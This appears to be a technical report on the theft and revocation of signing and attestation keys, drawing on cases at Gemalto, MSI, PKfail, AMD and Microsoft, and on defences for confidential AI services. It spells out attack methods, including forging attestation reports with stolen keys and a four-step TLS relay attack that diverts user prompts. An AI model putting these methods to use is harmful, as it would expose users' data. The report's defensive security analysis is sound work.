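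Gemalto (2015) published its own findings six days later and concluded that the operation had probably happened. In June 2010, its staff had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, attackers sent an operator emails that appeared to come from Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could download malicious code. Attackers also tried to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

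Gemalto said that it did not store SIM keys on the office network and had found no intrusion in the isolated networks that handled them. It denied that a massive theft could have occurred. It said that the agencies wanted to intercept keys in transit, and that by 2010 Gemalto normally sent them through a secure transfer system. The number of stolen keys remains unknown. The documents mention 300,000 keys from a Somali operator, but Gemalto said it had never sold cards to that company.

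Gemalto investigated itself for six days, about events nearly five years old, and could easily have missed something. Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* quotes a later Intercept report in which security researchers said Gemalto had "dramatically underplayed" the attack. The best evidence that the secure transfer system worked is the agencies' own document, which records that interception failed against Pakistani networks. Gemalto confirmed that it was using the system for transfers to Pakistani operators at the time.

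The documents also suggest that manufacturers were a small part of the problem, since only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges listed, about 2%, came from SIM suppliers. A chip maker that injects secrets from outside, or sends key material to cloud companies, likewise depends on how carefully the other party handles those secrets.

In its statement, Gemalto recommended newer cards and better encryption but did not announce a recall. It argued that stolen keys would expose only older 2G networks, and that most 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted three to six months. Server processors stay in use for years, so a chip maker could not wait for chips with stolen secrets to go out of use.

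### MSI: signing keys among the source code

MSI, a Taiwanese computer manufacturer, lost keys it used to sign firmware. Like a supplier's issuing key, such a key lets whoever has it make a false item pass as genuine. In March 2023, an extortion group called Money Message targeted the company. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* reports that the group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data, demanded $4 million and later began publishing what it had taken.

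The data included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a signature on a PC's firmware before running it. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, lists Boot Guard keys for 166 products and other firmware signing keys for 57. Earlier press reports, including one from BleepingComputer, put the number of Boot Guard products at 116, and Binarly (2025) puts it at "more than 100".

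Anyone with one of these Boot Guard keys can sign altered firmware that an affected machine will accept. MSI can't fix this by choosing a new key, because each machine's fuses contain a hash of the old one. Binarly says that revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design. It found no malicious code from the breach in the firmware on MSI's website, so the leak apparently did not lead to tampered updates.

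Intel told BleepingComputer that computer manufacturers generate Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel's own signing keys. But Binarly suggested that Intel might be generating keys on manufacturers' behalf, because it had found Intel and Supermicro devices that shared a key from a separate leak in 2022. A more powerful key in the MSI data, one that can unlock debugging, also turned up on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies, so a buyer who avoided MSI could still own a machine that trusted a leaked key.

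The public accounts don't establish which MSI employees could read the keys. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) reviewed this and similar leaks and found private keys that companies had left unencrypted or protected with easily guessed passwords. Later, in March 2025, Binarly received a tip about a possible leak at another manufacturer, Clevo. Clevo's own firmware update package contained Boot Guard private keys alongside user manuals and internal tools.

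### PKfail: a test key in finished computers

Secure Boot is a separate check that lets a PC start only approved software. The holder of its top key, the Platform Key, can change the lists of approved and forbidden software. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many computer manufacturers, gave them test Platform Keys with names such as "DO NOT TRUST". Manufacturers were supposed to replace the test keys with their own before selling computers, but many did not.

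At least one company further down the supply chain had the private half of a test key. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that someone, apparently an employee of a firm that develops firmware for several brands, posted it publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub in a file encrypted with a four-character password. A standard keyboard allows about 81 million such passwords, and a computer trying a million a second would test them all in under a minute and a half. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the file appeared in January 2023 and stayed up until June.

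Binarly found 22 different test keys in firmware that manufacturers released between 2012 and 2024. It listed almost 900 affected devices. TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive* reports that voting machines, medical devices and cash machines were also affected.

The warning in the key's name had no effect because the firmware never checked it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the firmware only compares a key with its local database. AMI told the Center that it supplies test keys for development, not production. Phoenix, a competitor, said that every independent firmware supplier has had a customer who failed to replace a test key.

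Platform Keys were easier to replace than MSI's Boot Guard keys because they are stored in memory that an update can rewrite. Supermicro fixed its firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the keys. Intel replied that it no longer supported its affected products, so their owners may never get an update from Intel. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were finding almost no new firmware with the problem, though older machines may still have the test keys.

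AMD made a related mistake in its processors. According to Matrosov and Pagani, Google researchers found that AMD's check on microcode updates used an example key printed in a NIST publication, which AMD reused from its first Zen processors to at least Zen 4. Nobody had to break into AMD to get the key, and with it the researchers could create microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's. The key did not sign attestation certificates.

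### Microsoft: an online service that signs logins

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, an online service signs a token that identifies the user to other services. Like AMD's intermediate key, the signing key must always be available. In 2023, attackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen copy to forge tokens and read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that several sources link the group to China, and that industry researchers also link it to the theft from RSA.

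Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, and after that process caused a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

The key should have worked only for personal accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company's email developers wrongly assumed a software library checked which kind of account a key could sign for. Without that check, the attackers could open nearly any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. They got into accounts at 22 organizations, as well as 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

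The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, when one of the department's custom alerts flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft at the time provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few of the other victims had.

Nobody has established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft first said that its signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved the key in a snapshot of its memory. By this account, staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the attackers could have reached it through an engineer's account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this, saying it had not found any snapshot that contained the key. It still considered a mistake of this general kind the most likely cause, but no longer had the logs to confirm it. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider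 while the key was being created. The Board warned that a company can't know whether it has closed the gap if it doesn't know how it lost the key. The Board also could not rule out that the attackers had taken other keys.

Replacing the keys, by contrast, took days. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on its systems in late June, cleared stored credentials that depended on it and had replaced other signing keys by 3 July. Customers didn't need new hardware. Because Microsoft's service no longer signed with the old key, any later attempt to use it helped Microsoft identify the attackers.

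*Securing our future* (2025) reports that Microsoft has since moved its login signing keys into HSMs, where they are replaced automatically, and moved the signing service for personal accounts into confidential virtual machines. According to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative*, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign logins for organizations had also been moved to confidential virtual machines by November 2025. The security of those logins now depends partly on the chip makers' keys.

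### Has anyone stolen an attestation root key?

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of anyone stealing an attestation root key from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Apple. The attestation secrets that researchers exposed in 2025 and 2026 came from individual processors, not from the companies' issuers. Matrosov and Pagani's list of firmware key failures doesn't include an attestation root either, but they weren't trying to survey attestation issuers.

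How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of a theft at one of these companies over some period, and that half of all such thefts come to light. If no report has appeared, the chance that a theft happened falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

If only one theft in ten comes to light, the chance is still about 9.1%, so the silence has told outsiders very little.

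The earlier cases suggest a quiet theft could stay hidden for a long time. The alleged operation against Gemalto became public more than four years later, and only because someone leaked the agencies' documents. Storm-0558 may have had Microsoft's key for two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft could study the forged tokens because the attackers had to present them to its servers. But a forged attestation report goes to a user's device, which accepts it and has no reason to send it to the chip maker.

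The absence of public reports is much weaker evidence against theft by an intelligence agency that used a key sparingly than against theft by extortionists, who publish what they steal, as Money Message did. A root key that many people had copied would probably surface too.

### Which controls would have worked?

| Case | Nearest equivalent in attestation | What would probably have prevented it | What would not have been enough |
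|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | A manufacturer's copies of device secrets | Deleting each seed once the customer had it | Making the tokens harder to open |
| Gemalto | Secrets in transit to or from a factory | Encrypting every transfer between the two parties' HSMs | An HSM at the factory alone |
| MSI | A supplier's issuing key | Creating the keys in an HSM and never exporting them unencrypted | Storing the public key's hash in fuses |
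| PKfail | A supplier's issuing key, made for testing | An automatic check that rejects test keys before shipping | A warning in the key's name |
| Microsoft | An online signing service | Retiring the 2016 key on schedule | Requiring a quorum to switch the service on |

Deleting RSA's records would have protected only customers who had already received their seeds, and those customers would still have had to protect their own copies. If each token had signed its codes with a private key, no copy of its secret would have been needed outside the token. Chips that generate their own keys already have this advantage.

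An HSM would have helped most at MSI. Companies release new firmware rarely enough for several people to approve each signature, so MSI could have required a quorum with little extra work. In the PKfail case, manufacturers were already expected to use an HSM. The CERT Coordination Center says they should generate their Platform Keys in one, but this practice did not protect computers that shipped with AMI's test key still installed.

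At Microsoft, an HSM would have kept the key out of a memory snapshot, but it might not have prevented the theft, because nobody knows how the key was stolen. The Board accepts that conventional HSMs may not be practical for some very large services. A quorum could not have approved every login that such a service signs. Retiring the key on time would have made the stolen copy useless by 2023, though the attackers might have stolen the replacement key the same way.

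The Board also recommends that a service record every token it issues and reject any token that isn't in the record, even if its signature is valid. This works even when nobody notices that a key has been stolen. Google already does it where it can. The control would have blocked Storm-0558's forgeries, because Microsoft's signing service had never issued them. But the Board notes that it doesn't work when an outside service checks the token. Attestation has the same problem, because the user's device checks the report while the chip maker has the record.

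## What can be done after a key is exposed, and how can users depend less on it?

Users' devices check attestation reports themselves, so a chip maker that discovers a signing key has been stolen has to change what those devices accept. It can raise the minimum firmware version, publish a revocation, or get a new root key into the devices' software. The right remedy depends on which key the thief has.

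### Recovery, from one chip to the root

If a firmware bug leaks one attestation key, a patch that raises the security version gives the chip a new key, which the manufacturer certifies. The stolen key becomes useless once users' devices reject the old version.

A patch does not help when the attacker read the key from the memory bus, as in TEE.fail, because the attacker can extract the new key the same way. The manufacturer then has to revoke the certificate. Intel did this after the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. It updated its revocation lists and asked everyone who checks Intel reports to use lists dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025.

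Revocation blocks the stolen key, but the owner still has a server whose history is in doubt. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports after someone extracts a PCK. Elod pointed out that the extraction could have happened months or years before the server was installed, for instance on a second-hand processor. Nobody had replied by late November 2025.

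Sakurai (2026) suggests in *TEE Anchor* that buyers run SGX Factory Reset when they install a server, to clear platform information that someone could later use for forgery. On a server with several processors, this would presumably make the processors generate new platform keys and therefore a new PCK. The old PCK would still verify until Intel revoked it.

A stolen device secret is worse, because the thief can compute the chip's keys for every firmware version. The manufacturer has to revoke the chip, and the owner usually has to replace it. AMD's revocation list apparently can't revoke a single chip, because it follows the standard format, which identifies certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. The list can revoke an intermediate key, whose certificate has its own number. AMD could refuse to issue more certificates for the chip, but copies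 that customers have already downloaded would remain valid for up to seven years. A user's device can instead keep its own list of chip identifiers to reject.

Even that is not enough for AMD's Milan processors, because anyone who controls a Milan server's software and firmware can extract the processor's secret, and nobody has a list of the affected chips. A cautious service could stop accepting the whole family by removing the Milan root key from its software. Doing the same for Genoa would also reject AMD's Siena processors, which share Genoa's root and intermediate keys.

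If someone steals a factory's intermediate key, the secrets inside the chips are still safe. The manufacturer revokes the key, certifies a new one and recertifies the genuine chips. Intel and AMD supply chip certificates through online services, so owners could download replacements. Replacing a certificate is harder when it is stored in write-protected memory on the device, as with NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network adapter. When any certificate in a GPU's chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

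A revocation list can't fix the theft of a root key, because the thief can sign lists too. The manufacturer has to replace the root in every app and device that checks reports, and any that miss the update will keep accepting the thief's certificates. This could continue for decades, because AMD's root certificates last 25 years and Intel (2020) set its root to expire at the end of 2049. Existing chips could stay in use if the manufacturer recertified them under the new root. AMD may find this difficult, because it binds its root's public key to each device and its specification does not describe a way to replace it.

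| Exposed key | Does a firmware patch help? | What to revoke | What to recertify | When to replace hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attestation key | Yes, if a firmware bug leaked it | The old certificate or firmware version | The chip's new key | If the attacker can repeat the extraction |
| One device secret | No | All of that chip's certificates | Nothing, unless the owner can add a new secret | Usually |
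| Factory intermediate key | No | The intermediate's certificate | Every genuine chip under it | If the chip's certificate cannot be changed |
| Root key | No | The root itself, through software updates | The intermediates and the chips | If the chips cannot work with a new root |

Revoking a stolen firmware signing key requires a change on the chip itself. The fuses in CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra reference design can hold hashes of 16 vendor keys, and separate revocation fuses can be burned after the chip enters service. A vendor could therefore retire a leaked key and switch to a spare, which MSI could not do with its Boot Guard keys.

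### The three vendors' mechanisms

Intel publishes three revocation lists. The root key signs a list of revoked intermediates. The two intermediates, one for servers with several processors and one for single processors, each sign a list of revoked PCK certificates. The root key also certifies a separate key that signs data about which firmware versions are current. Someone who stole the separate key could presumably make an outdated server look up to date.

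Intel calls its firmware recovery process Trusted Computing Base Recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how it works:

1. Intel discloses a flaw and releases updated firmware.
2. It publishes new verification data and issues new PCK certificates.
3. The server's operator installs the update. For the flaws disclosed in February 2026, a fourth- or fifth-generation Xeon needs version 1.5.24 of the TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines. Some servers can load it while running, and others must restart. Certain microcode fixes also need a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.
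4. A verifier compares the server's versions with Intel's data and rates the server as up to date or out of date.

Step 4 can lag by a year because a verifier gets the "standard" version of the data unless it requests the "early" version, which Intel releases 12 months sooner. The February 2026 data becomes standard on 10 February 2027, so in early December 2026 a verifier with default settings still accepts TDX servers that lack those fixes.

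Intel allows this grace period so that operators can update before verifiers mark their machines as out of date. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of servers to restart, but in the meantime users trust servers with published flaws. A privacy service can request the early data and reject servers that have not updated. Intel has also added a way to list recent data sets, because several recoveries may occur between the early and standard versions.

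AMD relies on the version number in each certificate. The old certificate remains valid after an update, so the user's device has to enforce a higher minimum version. A device that only checks signatures will accept the old key until its certificate expires.

NVIDIA runs an online certificate status service instead. The verifier sends a certificate's serial number and hashes that identify its issuer, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100 GPU since July 2023 and NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs, since August 2024. It also covers the signed reference values for GPU drivers and firmware. If NVIDIA revokes the values for one driver or firmware version, the owner can switch to another version and keep the GPU.

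### Old answers and blocked requests

In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a certificate status answer is valid for 24 hours. An attacker could save a "good" answer just before a revocation and replay it until it expired. The verifier can prevent this by including a new random number in its request, because the signed answer must contain the same number. The number is optional, and NVIDIA's sample command turns off both the number and the check of the answer's signature. The command would be a bad template for a verifier, though it may be fine for inspecting a certificate by hand. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the number matched and whether the signature was valid, so a service can require both.

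Many verifiers save time by reusing the results of earlier revocation checks. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets software keep a result until a chosen time limit or the next scheduled update, whichever comes first. Software that ignores these limits can keep accepting a revoked key indefinitely. The TEE.fail bot came with a sample verification tool that used a saved copy of Intel's revocation list. Intel warned that the bot's forgeries would still pass that tool after the revocation, because nobody had refreshed the copy.

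If the status service does not respond, the verifier must either refuse the connection or proceed without the revocation check. If it refuses, an outage at NVIDIA can stop an AI service that is otherwise working. If it proceeds, an attacker can defeat revocation by blocking the request, which is easy for a dishonest operator whose network carries it.

Intel's Trust Authority service checks an Intel CPU itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel does not issue the token that confirms a successful check. NVIDIA's error codes distinguish a failed status request from a revoked certificate, so other services can treat an outage differently. For example, they could accept a recent saved answer for a few hours and then refuse new connections.

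### Thefts that nobody notices

Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. Suppose a thief copies an attestation key and the manufacturer finds out after 200 days, publishes a revocation three days later, and users' devices keep old answers for one more day. The thief can forge reports for

200 + 3 + 1 = 204 days

If devices kept answers for only an hour, this would fall by less than 0.5%. Earlier detection would help far more, but the chip maker normally doesn't see the forged reports.

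Regular key changes limit the damage even if nobody detects the theft. If users' devices require a newer AMD firmware version every six months, a stolen VCEK is useful for at most about six months after that key becomes current. AMD would have to raise the version number even when it had no flaw to fix. Regular changes don't stop a thief who has the device secret, or who can return to the server and extract the new key.

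### Certificates from an owner or tenant

The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity proposes a way to depend less on the manufacturer's keys. The owner of a data centre, or a tenant who rents a machine in it, creates its own root key and certifies each device:

1. The owner chooses one of the device's identity keys and asks for a certificate signing request.
2. The device signs the request with a key that the owner can already check, and lists the inputs from which it derived the chosen key.
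3. The owner checks that signature against the vendor's certificates and any other evidence it has.
4. The owner signs a certificate for the key, and the device stores it.
5. A verifier that trusts the owner's root asks the device to use this certificate when it attests.

Suppose the owner enrols 1,000 servers in March and someone steals the vendor's issuing key in June. The thief can make certificates under the vendor's root but not under the owner's, so verifiers that use the owner's root can keep trusting the 1,000 servers. But if the thief already had the key in February and nobody knew, the owner could have enrolled a fake server in March.

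Enrolment therefore still depends on the vendor, at least briefly. The Open Compute Project says that owners may also use other signals, but does not list them. A buyer could check the delivery records, inspect the hardware and connect to it directly before installation. After a known key theft, such evidence would be the main basis for enrolling new devices.

A tenant may want a key that also depends on the owner's settings and the first piece of replaceable firmware. If the owner changes either, the device derives a different key and the tenant's certificate stops working. The draft calls this deactivation and distinguishes it from revocation, because restoring the old firmware restores the old key. If the old firmware has a security flaw, the tenant still needs a revocation list.

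A user's device should require certificates from both the vendor and the owner of the hardware running a confidential AI service. An outsider who stole the vendor's key would then still need the owner's signature, and a dishonest owner would still need the vendor's. This would not stop a dishonest owner who had the vendor's stolen key, because they could produce both signatures.

The design is an unfinished draft with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. It leaves revocation out of scope and has only placeholders for confidential computing and for how a verifier discovers a device's keys. It also cannot be used on some current hardware, because NVIDIA does not support certificates from other issuers on its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips on its circuit boards.

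### A new secret from the owner

Owner-issued certificates offer more protection when the owner also adds field entropy to a Caliptra chip and certifies the resulting owner identity, the LDevID. A thief who copied the device secret in the supply chain can still sign a false LDevID, and a verifier that trusts only the vendor will accept it. A verifier that requires the owner's certificate will reject it.

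If the thief later reads the entropy too, the owner can fill an unused slot, which gives the chip an identity the thief cannot compute. The owner then has to revoke the old certificate and enrol the new identity in person, because a thief with the device secret could impersonate the chip over a network.

If an owner fills only one of the four 8-byte slots in CHIPS Alliance's fuse map, a thief who knows everything else has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) values to try, which a government might manage. Filling all four at once makes guessing infeasible but leaves no slots for a later recovery.

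### Lists of machines and their operators

A service can also publish a list of its machines, so that a key stolen from someone else's server cannot be used against its users. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a prototype of such a list. The organisation that runs a server signs a certificate containing the chip's permanent identifier. A user's device runs the normal attestation check, then compares the identifier in the report or vendor certificate with the one the organisation signed.

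Sakurai chose the identifier because attestation keys change with every security update, so using them would mean signing new certificates each time. The organisation can revoke a machine without waiting for the chip maker, for instance when it sells the server. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm, but Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation because no production hardware was available.

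Because TEE Anchor compares identifiers, the user's device relies on the vendor's certificate to connect an identifier to a key. A thief with the vendor's issuing key can therefore put a listed machine's identifier in a false certificate and pass the comparison. The Open Compute Project's certificate covers the device's key itself, so this forgery would fail. TEE Anchor is better suited to its intended purpose of rejecting keys extracted from machines outside guarded buildings.

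Intel already distributes a similar tool with its attestation software. The tool, Platform Ownership Endorsements, works only for Intel's technologies. AMD's VLEK certificates also identify a cloud provider, but that provider's servers share the key.

Data Center Execution Assurance, a research proposal, links the attestation report to a TPM whose key the cloud provider has certified. According to Sakurai, its designers measured about 550 milliseconds to get a signed statement from a hardware TPM and 300 from a virtual one. The TPM is another component that an attacker could break.

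All these methods show who claims to manage a machine but not where the machine is, so users still have to trust the operator to keep listed machines in a guarded building and to remove from the list any that leave it.

### Public logs and two vendors

A public log of chip certificates would help against a stolen issuing key. Users' devices would reject any certificate that wasn't in the log, so a thief would have to publish each false one there. Web browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for website certificates.

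No chip maker appears to publish such a log. AMD would have to add an entry for each chip at each firmware version, and chip identifiers in the log could reveal how many servers a cloud company owns. Publishing hashes of the certificates would hide the identifiers but make it harder for outsiders to spot an unexpected chip. Owners could publish their own enrolment certificates in the same way. If a vendor's key were later stolen, the log would show which servers the owner had enrolled before the theft.

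Intel's Trust Authority already combines evidence from Intel and NVIDIA, but TEE.fail defeated a combination of CPU and GPU evidence without stealing an NVIDIA key. The CPU and GPU signatures would be independent only if each vendor's hardware signed a value tied to the user's own connection and the user's device checked both.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|
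| Certificates from the owner or tenant | Draft standard | A fake that the owner accepted at enrolment |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | Available for Intel hardware | A physical attack on a listed machine |
| TEE Anchor | Working prototype | A stolen vendor issuing key |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Research proposal | A flaw in the TPM |
| Public log of chip certificates | No known example from a chip maker | A key copied from a genuine chip |
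| Evidence from two vendors | In use for CPUs and GPUs | A forged CPU report, if only software on that CPU checks the GPU |

### A valid report from the wrong machine

In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar's team (2026) examined services that attest while setting up a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They found diversion attacks, in which a user's device accepts a genuine report from one machine and sends its data to another. These attacks do not require a stolen attestation key or physical access to a server.

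One affected system is Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* explains that an attacker may be able to extract the temporary private key for a TLS connection, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attack then works as follows:

1. The user's device asks for a connection and sends a random number.
2. The genuine server produces a report containing that number and a hash of the temporary public key.
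3. The attacker, who has the matching private key, completes the connection on another machine and passes on the report.
4. The user's device finds nothing wrong with the report and sends its prompt to the attacker.

The attacker can forward the prompt to the genuine service and return its answer, so the user notices nothing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

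Sardar used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The flaw affects even the common combination of a random number and the server's public key. Meta's Private Processing uses the client's TLS random number alone. The result proves the designs are flawed, but it is not evidence that anyone has diverted WhatsApp users.

Neither the random number nor the hash of the public key depends on the secrets of the finished connection. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the internet standards group responsible for TLS, recommends tying the report to an exporter, a value that both ends compute from those secrets. The user's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the genuine server have different secrets, so their exporter values differ. If the server creates the report after the connection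 is complete and includes this value in it, the user's device can detect the substitution.

Developers have begun to respond. In July 2026, an industry group declared its sample implementation vulnerable and archived it, and the designers of a proposed standard withdrew their draft. Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast software uses the same combination as Cocos AI, published a security advisory on 29 July.

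A machine list would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need a connection key from a listed server. If the attacker got that key, the prompt could still go to another machine, and the report would pass the check because it came from a listed server.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key. This would expose every issuing key that uses these methods, even one that had never left its HSM. AMD signs its certificates with RSA, and Intel's root uses an elliptic curve. A manufacturer can generate new issuing keys with another algorithm, but a finished chip can use that algorithm for its permanent identity only if its designers built in support for it.

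Caliptra gives each chip two permanent identities, one based on elliptic curves (ECC) and one on the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. The factory obtains a certificate for each identity. Users' devices can check the ECC identity now and switch to the ML-DSA one later without replacing the chip.

According to CHIPS Alliance, an ECC signature takes 96 bytes and one of the new ML-DSA signatures takes 4,627, so the signatures in a chain of four certificates grow from 384 bytes to 18,508. Caliptra stores the factory signatures outside its own security block, in the larger chip's permanent memory or in another service.

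A vendor that certified only the ECC identity at the factory could add the ML-DSA certificate later. The chip would use its ECC key to sign a request containing its ML-DSA public key, much as in the Open Compute Project's enrolment. This has to happen while ECC is still secure, because once ECC is broken, an attacker could calculate the chip's ECC key and sign a request for a false ML-DSA key.

Two identities do not protect against theft of the device secret, because the chip derives both from it. They help only if the intermediate and root keys above the chip's own certificate also use ML-DSA and users' devices have the new root. Those devices must also stop accepting ECC on its own, since an attacker who can forge ECC signatures will present the ECC certificate.
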